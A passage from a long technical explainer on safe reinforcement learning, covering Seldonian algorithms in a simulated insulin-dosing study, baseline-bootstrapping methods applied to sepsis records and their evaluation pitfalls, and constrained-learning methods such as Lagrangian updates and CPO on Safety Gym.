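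The user must supply the reward, r′, the recorded days and the failure probability δ. A doctor who can recognise a bad day in the record can write r′ without knowing which values of CR and CF produce bad days.

### Choosing an algorithm instead of a policy

In ordinary machine learning, the stated problem is to find the policy θ with the highest value of some objective f(θ). A user who wants to exclude harmful policies must either know in advance which ones they are or find the right penalty weight. Thomas and colleagues instead state a problem for the person who designs the algorithm:

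maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Here f scores whole algorithms, for example by the average return of the policies they produce, and each gᵢ measures a harm the user wants to limit. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy the constraints but need not maximize f. The 2015 marketing algorithm is a special case in which the only permitted g concerns the return.

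A given policy either increases low blood sugar or doesn't, so only the choice of policy, which depends on the data, can have a failure probability. The constraint therefore has to apply to the algorithm that makes that choice.

Stating the problem this way moves most of the statistical work from the user to the designer. The designer proves once that the algorithm respects any g from a broad class, and a doctor with no training in statistics can then fill in r′ and δ. Thomas and colleagues leave the medical judgements to practitioners, such as whether slightly more time with mildly low blood sugar is acceptable if time with high blood sugar falls a great deal, and what "slightly" and "mildly" mean in numbers.

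### Split, select, test

The supplement to the 2019 paper gives a general-purpose algorithm that splits the data as the marketing algorithm did, into a set D₁ for candidate selection and a set D₂ for the safety test. The algorithm then applies one formula to each set.

1. Among the policies that satisfy m₁ + 2ts₁/√n₂ ≤ 0, candidate selection picks the one with the best estimated objective. Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates of g in D₁, n₂ is the size of D₂, and t comes from Student's t-test (about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample).
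2. The safety test computes m₂ + ts₂/√n₂ from D₂. If this upper bound on g is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The first formula predicts the result of the second, but with a margin twice as wide. Suppose that s₁ = s₂ = 0.1 and n₂ = 400. The margin in the safety test is then about 0.008, so candidate selection requires an estimated g of about −0.016 or lower. A candidate at −0.02 qualifies. It will probably do somewhat worse on new data, since the search favoured policies that happened to look good on D₁, but it still passes if its average in D₂ is −0.01. Without the doubling, candidate selection could pick a policy at −0.009, which would fail if it did even slightly worse on D₂. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that two is the right factor. They leave open whether it ensures that the algorithm eventually finds a solution, given enough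 data, whenever a clearly acceptable one exists.

No Solution Found is useful only where keeping the old policy is tolerable. The user also doesn't learn why the algorithm found no solution. The constraints may conflict, or there may be too little data, and the researchers list reporting the cause to the user as future work.

### Why the split gives the guarantee

Let U(θ, D₂) be the upper bound that the safety test computes for policy θ. A valid bound has the property that, for any policy fixed in advance,

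Pr(U(θ, D₂) < g(θ)) ≤ δ.

Candidate selection uses only D₁, so once D₁ is known, the candidate θc is fixed. D₂ is independent of D₁, so the property applies to θc just as it would to a policy chosen before any data were collected. No Solution Found counts as acceptable by definition, so the algorithm fails only if g(θc) > 0 and U(θc, D₂) ≤ 0. In that case U(θc, D₂) < g(θc), which has probability at most δ for every possible D₁, and therefore also on average over D₁. The algorithm thus returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ, however poor its candidate selection.

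The argument fails if the algorithm selects and tests a candidate on the same data, because the candidate then depends on the test data. Suppose that 27 policies are all harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one policy would pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, and an algorithm that searches for a passing policy would find it. Thomas and colleagues considered letting the algorithm return any policy it is 95% confident in, but rejected that rule for the same reason.

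When the list of policies is short, another solution is to test each one more strictly. If each of 27 tests has a failure probability of δ/27, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ, and the algorithm can use all the data for every test. It can also choose freely among the policies that pass, since all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

### The simulated patient

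The diabetes experiment used this second method, so it did not split the data. It ran on version 3.2 of T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in early testing of diabetes treatments. Most runs simulated one adult who ate three randomly sized meals a day at random times.

In the scenario, a doctor proposes a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Under the baseline policy, the calculator draws new values at random from these ranges every day. The ranges include nearly optimal settings, with CR around 10, and dangerous ones, with CR around 8.5. The two ranges form a rectangle, and each of the 27 candidate policies restricts the draw to a smaller rectangle inside it with a quarter of the area.

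The settings stay the same all day, so each day needs only one importance weight instead of the long products of weights that made marketing histories so hard to use. The weight is 4 if the day's settings fall inside the candidate's rectangle and 0 if they fall outside. The variant in the experiment drops the days outside and rescales the rest, so the basic estimate is the average of r′ over the days inside. With 75 days of records, about 19 fall inside each candidate's rectangle.

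Thomas and colleagues reduced the noise further with a second, inaccurate simulated patient. Its predictions explain part of the variation between days, so subtracting them makes the averages steadier. The second patient could not be used to choose the first one's treatment, because the settings that worked best for it would have given the first one frequent hypoglycemia.

The algorithm computes a lower bound on E[r′] for each candidate and an upper bound for the baseline. A candidate passes only if its lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's upper bound. This accounts for uncertainty about the baseline, unlike the marketing experiments, which treated an estimate of the baseline's return as exact. There are 28 bounds in all, so each gets a failure probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. For large samples, the margins are about one and a half times as wide as they would be with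 a single candidate.

### Results

For comparison, the team ran the same algorithm without the safety constraint. This version estimated the return of all 27 candidates and chose the one with the highest estimate, relying on the reward's penalty for low blood sugar. The team ran both versions 200 times on each amount of data, from 5 days to a year.

The version without the constraint always changed the policy, and with little data it often chose one that made low blood sugar more common. The version with the constraint did not choose such a policy in any trial. It sometimes found an acceptable new policy with one month of data, and with about 180 days or more it always did. Thomas and colleagues summarise this as one to five months of data, but their 2017 preprint gave three to six months.

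The constraint delayed new policies little longer than necessary. The constrained version began to produce them frequently at around 75 days, about when the version without the constraint had become safe in about 95% of trials. Under the baseline, the patient spent 1.02% of the time, about 15 minutes a day, at or below 70 mg/dL. Every policy that the constrained algorithm produced reduced this time and also had a higher return than the baseline, although the constraint did not require a higher return.

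Seeing no failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the algorithm rarely fails for this patient. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, 200 trials without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time. The result is weaker evidence when there was very little data, because the algorithm then usually returned No Solution Found, which cannot count as a failure. The algorithm used for comparison made no allowance for uncertainty, so the experiment shows that a safety test matters, but not that this one is better than other cautious methods.

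Thomas and colleagues argue that the doctor's range alone doesn't explain the protection, because the unconstrained algorithm had the same range and still caused harm.

Both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which neither was required to avoid. The team repeated the experiment with other definitions of harm, using 32 trials for each. When r′ counted only the minutes at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because fewer minutes carried any information. When r′ counted the minutes at or above 180, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. The team checked all 27 candidates and found that each one either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the return, so keeping the baseline was correct.

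The results held for all ten adults in the simulator under four definitions of harm, with 32 trials of each combination. The team kept the same starting ranges, which were poor choices for some patients. The failure rate stayed well below 5% throughout.

### What the guarantee covers

If a real patient received a new policy from this algorithm, the guarantee would apply to the patient's average day. A policy could satisfy it by slightly improving most nights while making one night a year much worse. The squared penalty gives some protection, since a minute at 40 mg/dL counts about 14 times as much as one at 90. But it also penalizes levels that are not dangerous. A minute at 70 counts about 4.5 times as much as one at 90, so a policy could add some time at 70, remove more time at 90, and pass. That did not happen in the experiment, but the guarantee does not exclude it. A doctor concerned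 about the worst nights would have to write an r′ that counts them.

The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, so if the old policy causes hypoglycemia every week, the new one may too. In the experiment, the baseline was drawn at random from a range that included dangerous settings. A baseline like that is easier to beat than a careful doctor's single best guess. As in marketing, the method needs records with some randomness. The patient must therefore spend weeks or months on varying doses, some of them bad, before the algorithm can recommend anything, and the guarantee does not cover this period.

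Finally, it covers only one run of the algorithm, and the failure probabilities of repeated runs can add up, as they did in marketing. Thomas and colleagues consider repeated use the most important extension of the framework, and they suggest confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often someone checks the data as they accumulate.

The researchers present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the algorithm in its current form on patients. Their calculator ignores insulin still active from earlier doses, and their simulation leaves out physical activity and keeps the background dose constant. Insulin controllers based on other methods are already in clinical use, and the researchers see their method as a complement that could tune such devices for individual patients.

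### Approximate bounds and rare events

The algorithm in the diabetes experiment is not strictly Seldonian, because it uses Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian, their new name for what the marketing papers called "semi-safe". They defend these algorithms on the grounds that strict bounds can require a lot of data and that medical researchers already rely on t-tests when the stakes are high. They also warn that a user may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes. They ask designers to state the assumptions, and not to call an algorithm Seldonian just because they have declared that it applies only where the assumptions hold.

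In the marketing experiments, the t-test tended to err on the safe side because the rare extreme values were large gains. In medicine the rare extreme values are disasters, and the test can make a dangerous policy look safe. A sample that happens to contain no disaster has a good average and a small standard deviation, so the policy appears safe with little uncertainty.

As an extreme case, suppose r′ is −1 on a day with a severe episode and 0 otherwise, and severe episodes occur on 1% of days under the baseline and 2% under one of the candidates. The chance that 75 days of records contain no severe episode is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%. Then every average and standard deviation is zero, and all 27 candidates pass the published procedure, including the one that doubles the risk. Only the estimated return then determines which one the patient gets, so the true failure probability could be far above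 5%. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the possibility that r′ could have been −1, and with so few days it would reject all the candidates.

The score in the main experiment is much less prone to this problem, because every minute below 108 mg/dL contributes to the score. Quasi-Seldonian guarantees are therefore more credible for measures that vary from day to day than for rare catastrophes, even though users most want guarantees against catastrophes.

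### Patients who change

All of this assumes that the patient's body will respond tomorrow as it did during the recorded days. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) makes a weaker assumption. Its method aims to ensure, with probability at least 1 − α, that the new policy will do at least as well as the existing safe policy at a stated future time. Here α has the same role as δ, and the harm is a lower return, as in marketing.

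Their method forecasts how well the candidate policy will perform. For each past history, importance sampling estimates how well the candidate would have performed at that time. A regression fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. The existing policy's future performance is also unknown, so the method forecasts it the same way. The wild bootstrap, a resampling method for regression errors, gives each forecast a confidence bound at level α/2. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the existing policy's forecast. The method also splits the data, for the reason given in the proof above. If the fitted curve is a horizontal line, the method reduces to the usual one for a world that doesn't change.

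Past data can't be used to predict a future that may differ arbitrarily, so some assumption about the pace of change is necessary. Chandak and colleagues first considered limiting how fast the environment can change, but found that this still allows performance to change too much. For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible return is 100. If the transition probabilities change by 0.001 in total from one history to the next, their bound allows the expected return to change by about 10 each time. They instead assumed that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed set of simpler curves such as waves of different frequencies.

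A patient who slowly becomes less sensitive to insulin might fit this description, but one whose response changes overnight because of an infection would not, because the method does not allow for sudden jumps. The method also assumes that past actions do not affect how the environment changes. Diabetes may violate this assumption, since repeated moderate hypoglycemia can weaken a person's ability to notice the next episode, as Thomas and colleagues point out. Past doses would then affect how well the patient can respond to later ones.

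Other researchers have extended the framework. The University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety Research* page lists a method for cases where the population a system is used on differs from the one in its training data, and a security analysis of Seldonian reinforcement learning. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the framework to systems that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same data split, candidate selection and safety test for language models.

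### The public toolkit and an alternative to rejection

Shifting the burden from users to designers requires software that designers have already built. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents a set of free programs for this purpose. One part runs Seldonian algorithms on a user's data, another measures how they perform, and a graphical interface lets the user assemble a constraint from building blocks. The part that measures performance can also estimate, before deployment, how much data a given constraint will need.

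According to the project's website, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, Seldonian ML's software handles both prediction and reinforcement learning, but only for models with a fixed set of parameters, which excludes random forests, for example. In a tutorial on credit risk, Seldonian ML warns that the algorithms used there are technically quasi-Seldonian because they rely on Student's t-test. Users of ready-made software therefore still need to know which confidence bound it applies.

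A Seldonian algorithm either accepts or rejects its candidate, even though a rejected candidate may have needed only a small change. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead moves an untested policy back towards a safe one until the estimated risk is low enough. It caps the ratio of the deployed policy's probability of choosing an action to the safe policy's. Lowering the cap shifts the deployed policy from nearly the new policy to nearly the safe one. The method uses data from the safe policy to determine how high the cap can be. It needs no access to the new policy's training, so a hospital could in principle apply it to a policy bought from a supplier.

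Prinster and colleagues, however, guarantee that the expected loss stays below a limit, where the expectation also averages over the data used to set the cap. A method could meet a limit of 0.05 by producing a policy with no loss for 90% of data sets and a policy with a loss of 0.5 for the other 10%. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit on loss and δ = 0.05 could not do this, because it may return a policy above the limit for at most 5% of data sets. The Seldonian guarantee is stricter for a patient whose own records happen to be misleading. Both guarantees assume that the environment stays the same.

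## Sepsis treatment with several measures to protect at once

The insulin algorithm chose among 27 policies for one patient, whose doses a program had varied at random. Hospital records cover far more patients, but doctors chose their treatments, and a policy must specify treatments for hundreds of situations. Much of the research on this problem concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients who reach that stage, called septic shock, die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

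Researchers at Imperial College London trained a system, the AI Clinician, to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible actions, and therefore 18,750 combinations of state and action. For many of these combinations, doctors rarely or never chose that action in that state, so the records contain little evidence about them.

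### Keeping the baseline where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a four-step method that lets the new policy differ from the baseline only where the data are plentiful. SPIBB is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap used in marketing.

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state, and estimate from these records what reward and which next state usually follow.
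2. Mark every combination with a count below a threshold N. The new policy must take a marked action exactly as often as the baseline does.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated return.
4. Recompute the estimated returns under the new policy, because the value of an action depends on later treatment. Repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

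Suppose that N is 20, that the records contain 200 patients in one state, and that survival depends only on this one decision.

| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Baseline probability | Ordinary learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 140 | 112 (80%) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Low dose | 50 | 43 (86%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.95 |
| High dose | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The ordinary learner always gives the high dose because all ten patients who received it survived. If the true survival rate with that dose were 70%, all ten would still survive about 3% of the time, and with 750 states a few such flukes are almost certain. SPIBB leaves the high dose at 5% and moves everyone else to the low dose. Estimated survival rises by 0.70 × (0.86 − 0.80), or about 4 percentage points. This difference does not depend on the true effect of the high dose, because both policies use it equally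 often.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. If only five of the ten patients had survived, the variant would stop using the high dose. It has no proof of safety, but it was usually safer than the original method in their experiments.

### The guarantee and the count threshold

With probability at least 1 − δ, the return of the new policy π is at least J(b) − ζ, where J(b) is the return of the baseline and

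ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)) − (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(b)).

V is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Ĵ is a return in the model estimated from the records. The estimated improvement is subtracted from the first term, which allows for errors in that model. Quadrupling N halves the first term but also forces the new policy to copy the baseline in more places.

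SPIBB needs no separate safety test because its error bounds hold for all unmarked combinations at once, just as the insulin algorithm's bounds held for all 27 candidates. Laroche and colleagues call the guarantee Bayesian, meaning that the data are fixed and the environment is uncertain. But the error bounds in the proof treat the data as random, so δ means the same thing as in the insulin case.

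The bound is too loose to rule anything out in the main experiment, which used a grid with 25 squares and four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 128. N would have to be about 33 million to bring it down to 0.1.

The evidence for thresholds such as 10 or 20 therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times, with a baseline that scored 0.4 where the best policy scored 0.6. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were disastrous, sometimes even with large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. With N = 20, SPIBB stayed safe even in its worst 1% of runs and came close to the best policy on large data sets. In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline,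 the ordinary learner was safe and did better than SPIBB, so SPIBB's caution was unnecessary there. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided large losses in the worst runs.

A sharp threshold treats 19 records and 21 records very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget ε for each state:

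Σₐ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − b(a | s)| ≤ ε.

The error e(s, a) shrinks as the count grows, so a change to a rarely used action consumes more of the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues had claimed that these algorithms are provably safe. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that they are not in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, and proposed a corrected version. They also found that even the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful.

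### Several rewards and the user's preferences

A hospital may want better survival without more kidney damage or higher costs. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, gave each such measure its own reward and asked the user for a weight λₖ for each. Their algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise Σₖ λₖJₖ(π) subject to Pr(Jₖ(π) > Jₖ(b) − ζ for every k) > 1 − δ.

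The weights affect only the choice among acceptable policies. Even if a user sets the weight for kidney damage to zero, the constraint against making it worse still applies. If the constraint applied to the weighted sum instead, a policy could worsen kidney damage and still be accepted if it improved survival enough.

Satija and colleagues developed two ways to enforce the constraints. One of them, S-OPT, uses counts. In every state, it applies the budget ε and adds a condition for each reward. The new policy's choice of action must be at least as good as the baseline's according to the estimated model, assuming that the baseline makes all later decisions. If a low dose of vasopressor improves survival but harms the kidneys, S-OPT cannot simply move patients to it in that state, even if gains for the kidneys in other states would more than compensate. Scholl and colleagues criticised the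 original soft version, which lacks this condition, so their criticism does not automatically apply to S-OPT.

The theorem for S-OPT limits the loss on each reward to εV/(1 − γ), which is 100εV at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 10V, which rules nothing out because two returns between −V and V can differ by at most 2V.

H-OPT applies the safety test from the marketing method to each of the d rewards, with a failure probability of δ/d for each. It does not need a finite list of states, but its estimates vary more. Satija and colleagues tested ten mixtures of a candidate with the baseline and returned the best one that passed. They divided δ among the rewards but not among the mixtures, so the proof does not strictly cover this search. They also used Student's t-test for the bounds, because the stricter inequality they tried almost never allowed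 a change.

The researchers compared true failure rates on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with pits in about 30% of the squares. One reward was for reaching the goal quickly and the other for avoiding pits. The data sets contained between 10 and 2,000 histories, and δ was 0.1. A learner that maximised the weighted sum of the rewards often made one of the two measures worse, however much data it had. Adding the condition on each reward without allowing for uncertainty helped only when data were plentiful. S-OPT and H-OPT both kept their average failure rates below 10%, and S-OPT improved more on the baseline once the researchers had tuned ε. They tuned it on a grid where they could compute the true returns, which a hospital cannot do. Both methods still worked with 17 rewards, but with more they mostly returned the baseline.

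### The sepsis experiment

For sepsis, Satija and colleagues used records of 20,954 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston, with the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions. The first reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second was −10 each time the policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records for that state. This second reward penalizes choices with little evidence behind them rather than measuring harm to the patient.

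The table shows results for patients kept out of training, estimated with a "doubly robust" method, which combines importance sampling with a learned model.

| What the user weights | Method | Survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (doctors' own policy) | none | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| | S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| | H-OPT | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
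| | S-OPT | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| | H-OPT | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| Rare treatments only | Weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| | S-OPT | 76.1 | 0.07 |
| | H-OPT | 76.5 | 0.09 |

On these estimates, the weighted sum made one measure worse whenever the user cared only about the other, while S-OPT and H-OPT never did. The statistical guarantee contributed little to this result. For S-OPT, the researchers set δ to 1 and tuned only ε, so the guarantee holds "with probability at least 0". With equal weights, S-OPT's scores are identical to those of the learner that ignores uncertainty, which suggests that tuning had made the budget too large to have any effect. When the user weighted only survival, H-OPT appears to have returned the doctors' policy unchanged, since its score matches the one Satija and colleagues report elsewhere for the doctors on a test set.

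The high survival scores are also hard to believe. Survivors spent an average of about 57 hours in intensive care, or 14 four-hour blocks. After discounting, a policy that saved every patient after a stay of that length would score about 87. The estimates near 87 therefore imply almost no deaths in a group where 14% of patients died, and the estimate of 97.7 would also require much shorter stays. Satija and colleagues warn that their estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that nobody should treat the policies as ready for intensive care.

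Their count of recommended treatments is firmer evidence, because it does not depend on estimated outcomes. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. A learner trained only for survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, with a large dose in 295. S-OPT with equal weights recommended a vasopressor in 93, with a large dose in 47. The constrained policy is thus much closer to normal practice, although this does not show whether patients would do better.

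Deleting rare treatments from the data, a seemingly simpler method, gave worse results. The ordinary learner's survival score fell to about 11 when the team removed all combinations with fewer than 100 records, while the team's own approach still scored about 87 with the same definition of rare.

### What the records leave out

A count threshold protects against flukes in small samples, but not against unrecorded reasons for treatment. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state. Half of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside and have a 40% risk of death without a vasopressor, while the others have a 10% risk. The drug lowers everyone's risk by 5 percentage points. Doctors give it to 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others.

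About 14.5 of the 50 treated patients die (29%), compared with 8 of the 50 untreated patients (16%). The drug is helpful but looks harmful in these records, and a million more patients would only make the wrong conclusion more certain. Both treatments pass a threshold of 20. The marketing and insulin experiments avoided this misleading comparison because a program chose the actions with known probabilities, using only information that it also recorded.

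Researchers also do not know the probability that doctors would choose each treatment in a recorded state, so they must estimate it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that SPIBB can still guarantee improvement over the true baseline when it uses such an estimate. In the paper's experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly. This approach does not recover doctors' unrecorded reasons for their choices.

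Unrecorded causes also affect the evaluation of a finished policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis simulator by Oberst and Sontag in which the true outcomes are known. In this simulator, standard off-policy methods overestimated how well the learned policy performed, partly because the learner lacked some of the information that had influenced treatment.

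Importance sampling can even rate an obviously bad policy highly. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the histories of those who died get weights near zero, the deaths drop out of the estimate, and the policy scores well. The paper avoids off-policy evaluation for sepsis entirely.

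A 2019 critique, summarised in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), argued that a learner like the AI Clinician may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. The usual treatments have poor results in this group because the patients are so ill, and a rare treatment can look better by chance, which is the error SPIBB tries to prevent.

The system's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They argued that when the learned policy and the doctors disagree, importance sampling allows little inference about either, regardless of which was right. They also saw no sign of a bias towards the least sick patients. They agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their own estimator may be biased. Their defence of the calculation is reasonable, but they concede that the records provide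 the least evidence about the decisions where the system would change treatment.

Some accounts of the AI Clinician ignored this limitation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports lower mortality when prescribers "followed" the system's suggestions, but the doctors in the records had never seen them. Mortality was lower among patients whose treatment happened to match the suggestions, and those patients may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

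### Recent studies and trials

The AI Clinician divided each patient's record into four-hour steps. Researchers were still examining this basic design choice in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026).

Other work addresses narrower decisions that a trial can test. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to the usual first one, norepinephrine. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had started it at 0.37.

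*ABC’S of AI* urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier evidence suggests. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a slight harm. The paper also notes weaker evidence that timing matters, which could explain part of the difference.

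TREWS, a sepsis warning system, identifies patients at risk but does not choose their treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a prospective study of the system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain some of this gap.

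Random assignment removes that problem. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the VASSPR trial, which randomly assigns 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to periods with one of two strategies. Doctors are advised to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 on the norepinephrine scale, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial can show whether starting vasopressin earlier, as OVISS recommends, saves lives, but it does not test the OVISS rule or any other learned policy.

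## Simulated robots that must stay within a limit while they learn

The marketing, insulin and sepsis algorithms learn from stored records, so their policies can do harm only once someone uses them. A robot that learns by trial and error can do harm while it is learning, because it has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of those actions cause collisions. The limit therefore has to cover every policy the robot uses during training, as well as the final one.

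In November 2019 OpenAI released a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how well algorithms stay within a limit while they learn. In the goal-seeking tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. Its expected total cost per run must stay below a set limit. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

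*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 main tasks of graded difficulty. The layout changes at random before every run, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route. The paper recommends reporting the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets the limit, and the "cost rate", which is the average cost over all of training. Some earlier researchers had only compared training curves by eye and preferred the algorithm with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

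The cost rate matters because the robot may use thousands of other policies before it finds the best one. The right weight for a fixed penalty is hard to choose, and even that weight makes only the best policy safe.

Ray and his co-authors also answer the objection that somebody must still write the cost function and may get it wrong, as can happen with a reward. They reply that a cost function, like a reward, can be learned from human judgements, and that it should carry over to new tasks better than a reward does. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture, and the benchmark does not test it.

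### A penalty weight that changes during training

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight λ, now called the multiplier, during training. Researchers later used it to train language models too. Given a limit d on the average cost per run, the method repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy several times and measure its average cost C.
2. Change the policy slightly to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
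3. Replace λ with λ + η(C − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.

The table shows three updates with d = 25, η = 0.02 and λ starting at 0.5.

| Update | Average cost C | C − d | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +0.70 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | +0.30 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | −0.20 | 1.30 |

The designer sets the limit directly instead of guessing λ. But λ rises only after the robot has touched too many hazards. The first two policies in the table were over the limit, and the average cost across all three was about 38, but a test of the last policy alone would not reveal this. The robot stays above the limit for a long time if η is small. A large η makes λ rise too far, so the robot avoids hazards more than it needs to, and λ then falls until the cost is too high again.

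Such swings can continue forever, as in the earlier example of a single choice between a risky and a safe action. The risky action had reward 1 and harm 1, and average harm could not exceed 0.5. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0.97, and the learner switches fully to the best policy for each λ. At 0.97 it takes the risky action, the harm is 0.5 over the limit, and λ rises to 1.02. It then takes the safe action, and λ falls back to 0.97. Averaged over training, the harm is exactly 0.5, but half the policies have twice the permitted harm. A neural network changes more gradually, so it can pass through the mixtures in between, but the three steps don't ensure that it stops at the right one.

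### Predicting the cost before changing the policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training near the limit. Before adopting a new policy, CPO predicts where it will fall relative to that limit.

The prediction uses the cost advantage A(s, a). This is the extra future cost to expect if the robot takes action a in situation s and then goes back to its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The cost of a new policy π′ is exactly

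J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where π is the current policy and the average is over the situations and actions that arise under π′. The robot has not run π′, so it has no sample of those situations. CPO uses the situations that arise under π instead. It needs importance weights only for one action at a time, which avoids the long products of weights that caused trouble in marketing.

The substitution works if the two policies visit nearly the same places. A robot that steers slightly further left at every step may end up in a part of the room that the old policy never reached, and the prediction then leaves out whatever is there. CPO therefore also limits how much the policy may change in one update. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, may not exceed a number κ. The policies within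 this limit form the trust region. From this region, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is at most d.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is then at most

d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any situation. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the second term to 1 would require κ to be about 20,000 times smaller, and the robot would hardly learn.

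The same paper derives a stricter update that never lowers the return and never breaks the limit, provided that the first policy meets it. This update penalizes every departure from the current policy. The researchers expected its steps to be too small in practice when γ is close to 1, so they gave up the strict guarantee to allow larger steps.

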